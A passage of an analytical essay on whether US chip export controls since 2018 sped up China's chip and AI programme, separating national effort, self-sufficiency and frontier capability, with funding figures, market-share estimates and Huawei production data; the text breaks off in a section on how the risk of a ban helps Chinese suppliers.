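# National effort versus AI capability when a country is denied technology

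## US technology restrictions on China and the claim that they sped China up

Technology denial is an attempt by one country to keep another from buying, renting or learning to make a technology. Its main tool is export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain buyers or countries without a licence. Since 2018 the United States has used such controls to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), says the controls aim to sustain the American lead in chips and artificial intelligence (AI) and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including military ones.

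Over the same years, China's leaders have pushed for self-reliance in chips, and Chinese developers have released strong AI models. Many commentators conclude from this that the controls backfired, because cutting China off sped up the programme the United States wanted to slow. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the hardware and of what the United States restricted and when.

### The hardware

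A chip, or semiconductor, is usually smaller than a postage stamp. It holds billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. AI needs many chips because of how developers train models. A model is a very large set of numbers. Training software repeatedly feeds it text or images, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

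Training an advanced model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. A US rule of January 2025, since dropped, set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations in training. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second (a round figure for a good AI chip) would need about 3,200 years to reach that total. Twenty thousand of them, sharing the work perfectly, would need about two months. This processing power is usually called compute. Developers also need it after training, to run experiments and answer users.

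Training therefore runs on a cluster, in effect a supercomputer that links thousands of chips to work on one model. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, points out in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that training also needs consistent hardware for weeks at a time, which occasional small batches of assorted chips cannot supply.

Most AI chips descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many small calculations at once, where an ordinary processor performs a few in sequence. The best-known come from the American company Nvidia. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ranks Nvidia's A100 and H100 among the industry's most critical tools. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange results, so the speed of the link between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. When US rules barred the A100 and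 H100 from China, Nvidia designed two variants for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800, by slowing the link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

High-bandwidth memory addresses a different bottleneck, the speed at which data reaches the processor. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. Without this memory, an AI chip spends much of its time idle, waiting for data.

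A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technique, named for a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) that no longer matches any real dimension on the chip. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, which fit more transistors (the switches that do the computing) into the same area and do more computing with the same electricity. In 2023 the most advanced nodes were 2 to 3 nm. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing a 7 nm phone chip, and China's best maker of lithography machines was promising equipment for 28 nm.

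Lithography machines largely determine which node a factory can reach. They project the circuit pattern as light onto a disc of silicon, and shorter wavelengths produce finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them commercially. ASML also sells older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and SMIC made its 7 nm chip with these. Making chips this fine with DUV generally requires printing a single layer in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

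A developer does not need to own this equipment, because cloud companies rent out computing time in their data centres. A customer on another continent can send in data and collect a trained model. A Chinese company could therefore use chips that it could not lawfully import. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service still counted third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain open to China.

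### The restrictions from 2018 to 2024

Some of the measures below apply to a particular company, while others restrict a product for all of China. Most come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to the foreign organisations on its Entity List.

- April 2018: the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from all goods under US export rules. The stated reason, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), was that ZTE had lied to officials after its illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea.
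- May 2019: the telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States went on the Entity List. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the main ground is an indictment over dealings with Iran. In 2020 the bureau extended its reach to chips that any firm, anywhere, makes for Huawei with US technology.
- June 2019: ASML's Dutch licence to ship one EUV machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer lapsed unused, and the Dutch government did not renew it. Press reports identified the customer as SMIC.
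- December 2020: SMIC itself went on the Entity List, over what the U.S. Department of Commerce described as ties to China's military industry. The department would now presume against a licence for anything uniquely required to make chips at 10 nm or below.
- October 2022: the first broad country-wide rules covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and restricted the help that Americans may give to advanced Chinese factories.
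- October 2023: an extension caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia answered with a further chip for China, the H20.
- December 2024: another extension added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

Accounts of the EUV sale differ on who stopped it. Fortune (2024) attributes the block to US rules. Reuters' fuller account, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, reports that the Commerce Department audited the machine and found less than the 25% American content that would have given Washington authority over the sale. American officials then lobbied the Dutch government and gave the prime minister a classified intelligence report.

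The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets thresholds for chip factories in China. One covers processors with modern, non-flat transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below, and two others cover memory chips. License applications to supply Chinese-owned factories that meet any of these thresholds face a presumption of denial, while the bureau decides case by case for foreign-owned factories in China.

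Washington later allowed some sales again, first of the H20 in the summer of 2025 and then of the more powerful H200, under a January 2026 rule (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In November 2026 it tightened access with a rule that requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

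The US controls imposed since 2018 differ in purpose and scope. The ZTE order punished one company for lying about sanctions offences, and no country-wide rule covered AI chips as a class until October 2022. A claim that the controls sped China up therefore needs to specify which ones, because the 2022 rules could not have caused a change in 2019 unless Chinese firms anticipated them.

### Three readings of "accelerated"

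Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* take the view that US export controls hastened China's drive for technological independence. FDD and another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, hold that China had chosen that course before the controls came.

Part of the disagreement is about a word. "The controls accelerated China's programme" can mean any of these:

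- China tries harder. Its government and companies put in more money and give the matter a higher priority than they otherwise would. This is a claim about national effort.
- China depends less on foreigners. Its own makers supply a larger share of the chips and machines that it uses, and do so earlier. This is a claim about self-sufficiency.
- China reaches frontier AI sooner. Its best systems draw level with the best in the world at an earlier date. This is a claim about capability.

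Every version of the claim that the controls sped China up compares China today with a China that never faced them, which nobody can observe. Each version also needs different evidence: budgets for effort, market shares for self-sufficiency, and tests of AI models for capability. The CSIS paper on equipment makers distinguishes effort from self-sufficiency. It finds strong evidence that the controls made Chinese officials and firms more eager to build up local suppliers, but argues that this does not amount to faster progress towards replacing foreign ones.

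Other writers do not separate these meanings. Castro, who heads a think tank partly funded by corporations, writes that Chinese firms have accelerated their efforts to build alternatives, that Chinese chip companies are gaining market share, and that Chinese AI models continue to improve. The first claim is about effort, the second about self-sufficiency, and the third about capability. The third is weaker evidence than it seems that the controls sped China up, because AI models have also improved in the United States. The controls hastened frontier AI in China only if Chinese models are better now than they would have been with free access to American chips.

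A hypothetical case shows how much the readings can differ. A country buys all its AI chips abroad and spends a little on its own chip industry. A rival then bans chip sales to it. The country doubles its spending and buys domestic chips, which cost more and do a third as much work as the imported ones.

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending a year | $10 billion | $20 billion |
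| Spending on factories, tools and research at home | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Spending on AI chips | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Price of a chip | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Chips bought a year | 400,000 foreign | 400,000 home-made |
| Compute gained a year, in foreign-chip equivalents | 400,000 | about 133,000 |
| Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 0% | 100% |

The country is plainly trying harder, and it no longer depends on foreign AI chips. But if a frontier model takes the compute of 400,000 foreign chips, the country would have enough by the end of the first year without the ban, and only by the end of the third with it. By then the frontier would probably have moved on. In this example, the ban accelerated the country's effort and its self-sufficiency in chips, but slowed its progress in AI.

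The same example can also give the opposite result. If the new factories succeed and, from the fourth year, make chips as good as the foreign ones for $10,000 each, the country adds a million a year. By the end of the fifth year it has the compute of 2.4 million foreign chips, against 2 million had there been no ban, so critics of the ban have a case on capability too. The budget is $20 billion a year in both versions, but they differ in the conversion rate, which is the capability each unit of effort yields, and in how long the factories take to pay off.

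## What counts as national effort: money, political priority and declared intent

National effort has three parts: the money government and companies spend, the priority the government gives the goal over its other goals, and the intent its leaders declare. Observers usually estimate spending from announced budgets, and judge priority from orders and planning documents and intent from speeches. Each of these indicators can rise without any increase in actual effort.

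### Money

China's best-known source of chip money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, through which the state buys stakes in chip companies. Fortune (2024) gives its three rounds as 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The third round is slightly larger than the first two combined.

A sum like this can be at very different distances from a building site:

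- Reported: unnamed people tell a journalist that officials are considering it.
- Announced: an official names the figure in public, sometimes only as a forecast.
- Committed: identified investors have undertaken to pay.
- Spent: the money has gone to builders, toolmakers and engineers.

In May 2024 the third round was committed money. The Finance Ministry and 18 other shareholders had registered the capital, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024), and six state banks had pledged 114 billion yuan of it, about a third. Registered capital is the amount shareholders undertake to pay in. The fund still had to choose companies to invest in, and those companies had to turn the investment into products or plants. The titles of Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) and Tom's Hardware's *China pours more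 money into Big Fund III* describe the money as already flowing. Tom's Hardware adds that the original plan was to raise $27 billion, so a tally based on early figures would have been $20.5 billion too low.

Estimates of the cumulative total vary even more. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites an estimate of $150 billion in Chinese public funding for chips since 2014, nearly three times the $52.7 billion that the main American chip subsidy law authorised in 2022. According to CSIS's paper on equipment makers, Chinese toolmakers alone have received hundreds of billions of dollars in government investments, tax credits and subsidies. Toolmakers are only one part of the chip industry, so the two figures cannot both be right if they count the same things.

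State support comes in forms that do not add up cleanly. A grant is not repaid, a loan should be repaid with interest, an equity stake may gain value, and a tax exemption never appears as spending. Local governments also run their own funds. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* counts 15 of them, worth $25 billion. Whatever the right total is, the $150 billion figure starts in 2014, four years before the United States cut off ZTE, so it cannot by itself measure a response to the controls.

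Few of the newer sums had got as far as a commitment when the press reported them:

- 2025: a fund of up to 1 trillion yuan for technology start-ups, which China announced, according to Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026). A separate AI fund dates from January of that year. By May 2026 it intended to lead an investment round that could bring DeepSeek 3 to 4 billion yuan.
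- December 2025: incentives of 200 to 500 billion yuan ($28 to $70 billion) for chipmakers. Officials were still discussing them, according to Bloomberg's *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025), whose title uses the top of the range. Trivium China's *China reportedly considering tremendously large chip support package* (2025) is more cautious.
- June 2026: about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years for data centres, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of the technology. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* relies on unnamed people who described the talks as early. There was no official confirmation, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*.
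- June 2026: a private equity fund of 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million) that chip companies launched themselves, described by Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*.
- July 2026: 4.999 billion yuan that the insurer China Life planned to put into a new chip fund of 5 billion, according to Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*.
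- July 2026: 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. A spokesperson for the state planning agency gave this as an expectation, in Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

The smallest sums on this list are the closest to being paid. China Life's contribution is about one eight-hundredth of the 4 trillion yuan that the planners expect.

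The two largest figures shouldn't be added together, because the larger may well include the smaller. Both cover computing networks over roughly the same five years and belong to an infrastructure programme called Six Networks. The plan Bloomberg described would rely mainly on government borrowing and leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the planning agency expects companies to supply most of its 4 trillion.

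It is also unclear how much of this money is a response to the United States. Six Networks covers water pipes and logistics as well as computing, and Xinhua presents it as a way to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. AI spending can also rise sharply without any denial of technology. American technology companies, which have not been cut off from chips, were setting aside $725 billion for AI in 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg.

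### The trillion-yuan package

The largest chip subsidy in the debate may never have been funded. In December 2022, two months after the first country-wide US rules, three unnamed sources told Reuters that Beijing was working on a five-year package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) for its chip industry, mainly in subsidies and tax credits (carried by The Business Standard as *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*). In January 2023 Bloomberg, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the plan was on pause. CSIS, which recounts both reports, notes that the government never publicly announced the plan.

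This sum is nearly three times the Big Fund's third round, so any tally that includes it consists largely of money that nobody is known to have paid. It is some evidence of priority, but the evidence is mixed. If both reports were right, officials considered a very large response to the October rules and then gave something else priority.

The package may have come back later in smaller pieces, such as the 2024 fund and the incentives under discussion in 2025. If so, a tally should include only those pieces, because adding them to the original trillion would count the same money twice.

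### Buying foreign machines before a ban

Even confirmed spending by firms can be a misleading measure of national effort. A chipmaker that expects to lose access to foreign tools has good reason to buy as many as it can first. Economists would call this anticipation, because the firm is responding to controls that are not yet in force.

After the ZTE case, Chinese technology companies stockpiled far more chips and chipmaking equipment than they needed at the time, with what CSIS describes as extraordinary financial support from the government. Executives at their foreign suppliers called these customers "non-market demand" because they bought for strategic reasons unrelated to profit.

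The effect is visible in the revenues of the six largest toolmakers, which CSIS compiled: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron and Advantest of Japan, and ASML. The three American firms' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (2024 is an estimate), while the controls steadily tightened. Sales by ASML and the Japanese firms also grew faster in China than elsewhere.

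In July 2024 the chief executives of the toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less, because they were struggling to "digest" the machines they already had. CSIS infers that many of the machines were still waiting to be installed. A month later a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. None of this shows what share of the purchases was stockpiling. China also needed machines for the large amount of older-chip capacity it was building, which it would probably have built anyway.

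Stockpiling can raise spending in one year without raising the total over several years. Suppose a chipmaker plans to buy $1 billion worth of foreign tools in each of the next three years but, fearing a ban, buys all $3 billion worth in the first. Its spending triples that year and then falls to zero. All the money goes to foreign suppliers, and a Chinese toolmaker that hoped for an order in the second or third year doesn't get one. CSIS offers this as one possible reason why growth among Chinese toolmakers slowed after 2021.

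It is odd to count the stockpile as a drive for self-reliance. It still has some use to the country, because a factory with spare machines can keep running while domestic suppliers improve.

Fear of a ban can also push a company in the opposite direction. In 2019 the memory chipmaker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time, although CSIS notes that no significant US controls applied to the company at the time. Both responses cost money and look like effort in a budget, but only YMTC was trying to depend less on foreign suppliers.

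### Failed plants and corruption

Some of the money bought very little. Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip company, received tens of billions of yuan in loans and investments from the China Development Bank and state funds, and then went bankrupt. In 2022 the authorities arrested its head and the head of the Big Fund, which had invested heavily in it, and investigated both for corruption. Borst gives this account in *The Economic Costs of China's Self-Reliance Drive* and calls the waste in some sectors colossal.

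A failed plant still counts as effort, because engineers worked on it and the country gave up whatever else those people and that money could have done. The failure lowers the rate at which effort is converted into capability. Embezzled money does not count, because it puts no one to work on chips. A budget total includes both the failed plant and the stolen money, so it overstates the effort by the amount stolen and does not show the conversion rate.

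Borst also reports that subsidies to China's chip industry reached 10% of the firms' revenues in 2023, more than double the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A ratio like this is easier to compare across countries than a sum in yuan, but it also rises when subsidies stay the same and sales fall.

Many Chinese analysts regard overcapacity as a deliberate inefficiency rather than waste, according to Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*. In their view, provinces back rival firms, the weaker ones fail, and the survivors are fit to compete abroad. This argument may justify surplus factories, but it hardly justifies embezzlement, and China's leadership does not seem wholly persuaded by it either. On a visit to a computing hub in October 2026, Xi Jinping praised the industry's growth but warned against disorderly expansion, according to Ginger River Review's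 *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

The Big Fund raised its largest round two years after the scandals of 2022. The state's continued funding after such losses is better evidence of how much it wants a chip industry than the size of any single round.

### Political priority

A government reveals its priorities by what it gives up for them. The usual indicator is the wording of its orders and plans, but a government can call something a priority without giving up much for it.

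CSIS writes that in the years after the ZTE case, China's central government directed local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote chips. The phrase comes from an analysis by Tai Ming Cheung, Barry Naughton and Eric Hagt of a document that the State Council issued in July 2020. The document came out more than two years after the ZTE order and more than a year after Huawei went on the Entity List, so the timing does not single out the ZTE case as the cause.

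The same document also exempts most Chinese chip companies from most import duties and from corporate profit taxes, in some sectors for as long as ten years, according to CSIS. The revenue the state gives up is firmer evidence of priority than the order to do everything, since a local official can meet such a broad order with little action.

Orders to buy Chinese chips are even stronger evidence of national effort when the buyer must accept a worse product. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027 (CSIS does not say how many have complied). In November 2025 China began requiring Chinese AI chips in state-funded data centres. Duchâtel and colleagues write that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign components, while officials assessed projects further along case by case.

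Both orders suggest that Beijing puts independence from foreign suppliers ahead of cost and performance, at least where the state controls the buyer. They are poor evidence that it is rushing to build frontier AI. Telecoms equipment is not used to train AI models, and a data centre that replaces Nvidia chips with slower ones at the same price has less compute.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, is harder to interpret because summaries differ on what its "extraordinary measures" are for. Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the plan calls for such measures to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology, and for "decisive breakthroughs" in semiconductors, among other fields. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) links the measures to a list of core technologies that includes chips and machine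 tools. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) links them to leadership in AI and quantum technology.

Kreab also finds that the plan mentions AI far more often than chips, and interprets this as a shift away from chip self-sufficiency as the main measure of success and towards wide use of AI. The plan now has a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. But the plan runs to 62 chapters, and the priorities that the Congressional Research Service lists include corn, deep-sea engineering and large gas tankers, so a mention alone doesn't show how high a priority a subject is. The emphasis on home-grown innovation dates back to 2006, when China's leaders first set that direction.

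Provincial promises need the same caution. In January 2026 Zhejiang set a target of designing and making chips at 7 to 3 nm within five years, according to CSIS. In October Anhui promised stronger support for the memory maker CXMT, but Global Times' *Anhui pledges stronger support for CXMT as China accelerates chip development* gives no sum. Targets are more useful when outsiders can check them, and outsiders will be able to count the computing clusters included in a national roadmap of November 2026. Each cluster is to have more than 10,000 AI accelerator cards, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

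### Declared intent

After the ZTE case, Chinese leaders described imported technology as a danger. In a speech that CSIS dates to November 2018, Xi said that advanced technology was getting harder to obtain abroad, and that unilateralism and protectionism were "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". In September 2020 he compared the urgency of technological independence to that of China's nuclear weapons programme in the last century.

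CSIS treats such speeches as evidence that the ZTE ban was a turning point, and also cites other evidence from 2018. In July the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies that China depended on foreigners for, seven of them in chips. In November Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told an audience of national leaders that the ban showed why China should make its own core chips and software.

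Xi's word "forcing" is a causal claim that a leader would find useful whether or not it was true. Self-reliance is expensive and means worse products for a while, and people accept such sacrifices more readily if a foreign power seems to have left them no choice. But Borst notes that Xi had argued since early in his tenure, which began in 2012, that China must master core technologies because foreigners might one day withdraw them. By 2015, the government had also published targets for replacing imports. Xi's speech after ZTE may therefore have given a new reason for a policy he had already chosen.

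Speeches and formal documents also tend to come late in policymaking, after officials have studied the problem and agreed on what to do. CSIS judges that much of the shift in the State Council's July 2020 document began shortly after the ZTE case. Anyone who dated the shift by the document would place it about two years too late, and might attribute it to the wrong American measure.

A government's silence can be just as misleading. Chinese leaders stopped mentioning Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, after it provoked protests abroad, but CSIS sees ample evidence that they kept to it. State media also cut the phrase "self-reliance" from the international versions of Xi's 2018 speech. By September 2020, with the trade war well under way, officials were speaking bluntly again. A researcher who counted uses of "self-reliance" in English-language state media could easily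 mistake this new openness for greater effort.

A speech is better evidence when the government then changes what it does. According to CSIS, state support for chips grew after ZTE, and the government steered it away from the most profitable markets and towards products for which China depended on foreign suppliers, especially American ones. The US rules of October 2022 may have added little to China's intent. A senior US official told CSIS that, on a scale of one to ten, China's drive to rid its chip supply of American and allied technology was "already an eleven" before the rules. The official had an interest in thinking so, because it implies that the rules did little harm to US interests.

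## Self-sufficiency in chips and tools, and why it is not the same as capability

Much of this effort aims at self-sufficiency, the share of the chips and tools a country uses that it makes itself. That share rises when domestic makers produce more, but also when imports disappear.

Suppose a country uses 100 AI chips a year, most of them foreign, until a rival restricts sales:

| | Before | After |
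|---|---|---|
| Home-made chips | 20 | 30 |
| Imported chips | 80 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |
| Self-sufficiency | 20% | 50% |

Self-sufficiency has more than doubled even though the country has 40% fewer chips. Most of the rise comes from the fall in imports. If domestic makers had produced no extra chips, the domestic share would still have reached 40% (20 chips out of 50). If home-made chips are also weaker, as in the earlier example, computing power has fallen by more than 40%.

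Something similar may happen in China in 2027. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that after the November 2026 rule on rented chips, Tencent considered moving up to half of a planned Nvidia budget of at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) to Chinese suppliers. Yet Tencent will probably spend less in total in 2027 than in 2026, partly because Chinese factories can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

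### Chipmaking tools

CSIS's paper on equipment makers calculates that in 2023 Chinese firms supplied 9.6%, by dollar value, of the chipmaking tools bought by customers operating in China. The paper also cites an estimate of 15% from the research firm Bernstein and does not choose between the two. "Customers operating in China" would include foreign chipmakers' factories there, which have less reason to buy Chinese tools, so leaving them out would give a higher share.

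CSIS's paper on localisation puts the share much higher in the following years, at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, up from 10 to 15% before the controls tightened. To go from 9.6% to 25% in one year, Chinese toolmakers would have had to multiply their sales by 2.6 in a market that stayed the same size, and by more in a growing one. It is more likely that CSIS counts the share differently. Another figure in circulation for 2024 is 13.6%. It is unclear what this figure covers, but it would fit a gradual rise from 9.6% much better than 25% does.

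Stockpiling also distorts the domestic share. Suppose Chinese factories buy $5 billion of domestic tools and $45 billion of foreign ones, many of them for storage. The domestic share is 10%. The next year they install the stored machines and buy only $15 billion of new foreign tools. The domestic share rises to 25%, although Chinese toolmakers still sell only $5 billion. If Chinese orders fell in 2025, as ASML's chief executive had predicted, some of that year's rise may have happened this way.

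The 35% does not show that China met the 30% target in Made in China 2025, although CSIS's localisation paper says that it exceeds the target. The paper on equipment makers quotes the 2015 roadmap, whose 30% target was for tools that make chips at 20 to 14 nm. The localisation paper says that the recent gains probably come from tools for older nodes.

An average over all tools also doesn't show which types are missing. Chinese firms supply 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition, and one of them, Naura, reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. But a factory needs every type of tool, so a line with Chinese machines for nine of ten steps still can't make chips without a machine for the tenth. For advanced chips, that step is lithography, and the research group Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines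 until after 2030.

### Chips of all kinds

Chinese makers supplied about 30% of the chips China used in 2025, against a target of 70%, according to CSIS. That share covers all chips, including the cheap, older types used in cars and household appliances. China has done best with these older types and now has about half of the world's capacity to make them.

Growth in a country's total chipmaking capacity has little bearing on its AI capability. SMIC reported capacity of about 1.12 million wafers (discs of silicon, counted in eight-inch equivalents) a month at the end of September 2026, roughly 10% more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. But this total covers all of SMIC's production, so a new line for 28 nm car chips raises it as much as a line of the same size for AI processors would.

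### AI chips

Estimates for AI chips are higher and vary more. The market research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21% from 34% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). TrendForce had earlier projected that Chinese makers would have 50% of the AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. The bank UBS estimates that domestic makers supplied 40% of China's AI processors in 2025 and could supply nearly 90% in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

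For 2025, then, TrendForce's figures imply a domestic share of about 66%, and UBS's is 40%. TrendForce counts servers and UBS counts processors, and a further difference may lie in the unit. Imagine a market that buys 66 Chinese chips and 34 foreign ones, where a Chinese chip costs half as much and does a third of the work:

| Measured by | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 66% |
| Money spent | 49% |
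| Computing power | 39% |

The same sales can therefore produce estimates as far apart as those of TrendForce and UBS.

Market shares also leave out much of the foreign hardware that Chinese developers use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, forecast that about 65% of China's AI compute in 2027 would come from US-designed chips, counting legal, smuggled and rented ones, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

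That leaves at most 35% for Chinese designs, compared with TrendForce's 80% a year earlier. Both figures can be right, because TrendForce counts one year's servers inside China, while the think tank counts all the compute Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. The forecast also predates the November 2026 rule, which should reduce the rented part.

Finally, some "Chinese" chips are only partly Chinese. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Market-share figures based on who designed each chip count such chips as entirely domestic.

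### Computing power delivered

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Epoch puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. An H100-equivalent is the theoretical arithmetic speed of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100.

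Other estimates are similar. The Institute for Progress put Chinese production of AI chips at 1 to 2% of American production in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, an assumption it describes as very aggressive. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia also makes more chips and improves each one faster.

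These percentages are consistent with TrendForce's 80% because they compare Chinese suppliers with Nvidia or the United States, while TrendForce compares them with the Chinese market. A country can supply most of its own market and still have little compute by frontier standards if that market is small or its chips are slow.

H100-equivalents leave out some things developers care about, including memory speed and software. For running a trained model, the speed of a chip's memory often matters more than its arithmetic. If the 950DT, the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with faster memory, costs around $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Software favors Nvidia. Epoch writes that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run. By December 2026, though,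 DeepSeek was using the Ascend 950 to run a finished model, V4.1 Flash, for users, according to Freedom Bunker. Chinese chips seem to be replacing Nvidia's sooner for running models than for training them.

### What limits the output of Chinese AI chips

Liang and Li (2026) write in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's manufacturing capacity is a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. The November 2026 rule probably lengthened the queue for that capacity by making it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC's and Samsung's factories.

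SMIC also gets less out of each wafer. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. SMIC therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same circuit, and larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a fault. If faults fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the proportion of pieces of area A without a fault is e^(−DA). The two processor pieces in the Ascend 910C are roughly 665 square millimetres each, and the two in the Ascend 950 are roughly 400 each. At an assumed 0.2 faults per square centimetre, 26% of the larger pieces would be faultless, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch thinks that Huawei chose smaller pieces for the 950 because it now depends more on SMIC.

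The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch breaks down its estimate of Huawei's output by the memory in each chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

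Only 16% of the chips combine a Chinese processor with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. About a third depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and half use no high-bandwidth memory.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China had stockpiled 13 million foreign-made stacks of this memory, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 restrictions and their start. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

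Huawei will then depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and on smuggling. Morningstar estimates that at the end of 2026 CXMT will have about a sixth of the combined capacity of the world's three leading memory makers, and Epoch expects only 9% of CXMT's capacity to go to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

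### How the risk of a ban brings domestic makers customers

CSIS's localisation paper, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, gives the best explanation of how denial can help Chinese suppliers. For decades the government pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred foreign ones, which were better. Few customers wanted Chinese toolmakers' machines either, so the toolmakers' share stayed low through 2021 despite state support since 2014. Without customers, a supplier earns little to spend on research and gets few reports of what goes wrong in use, so its next product is not much better.

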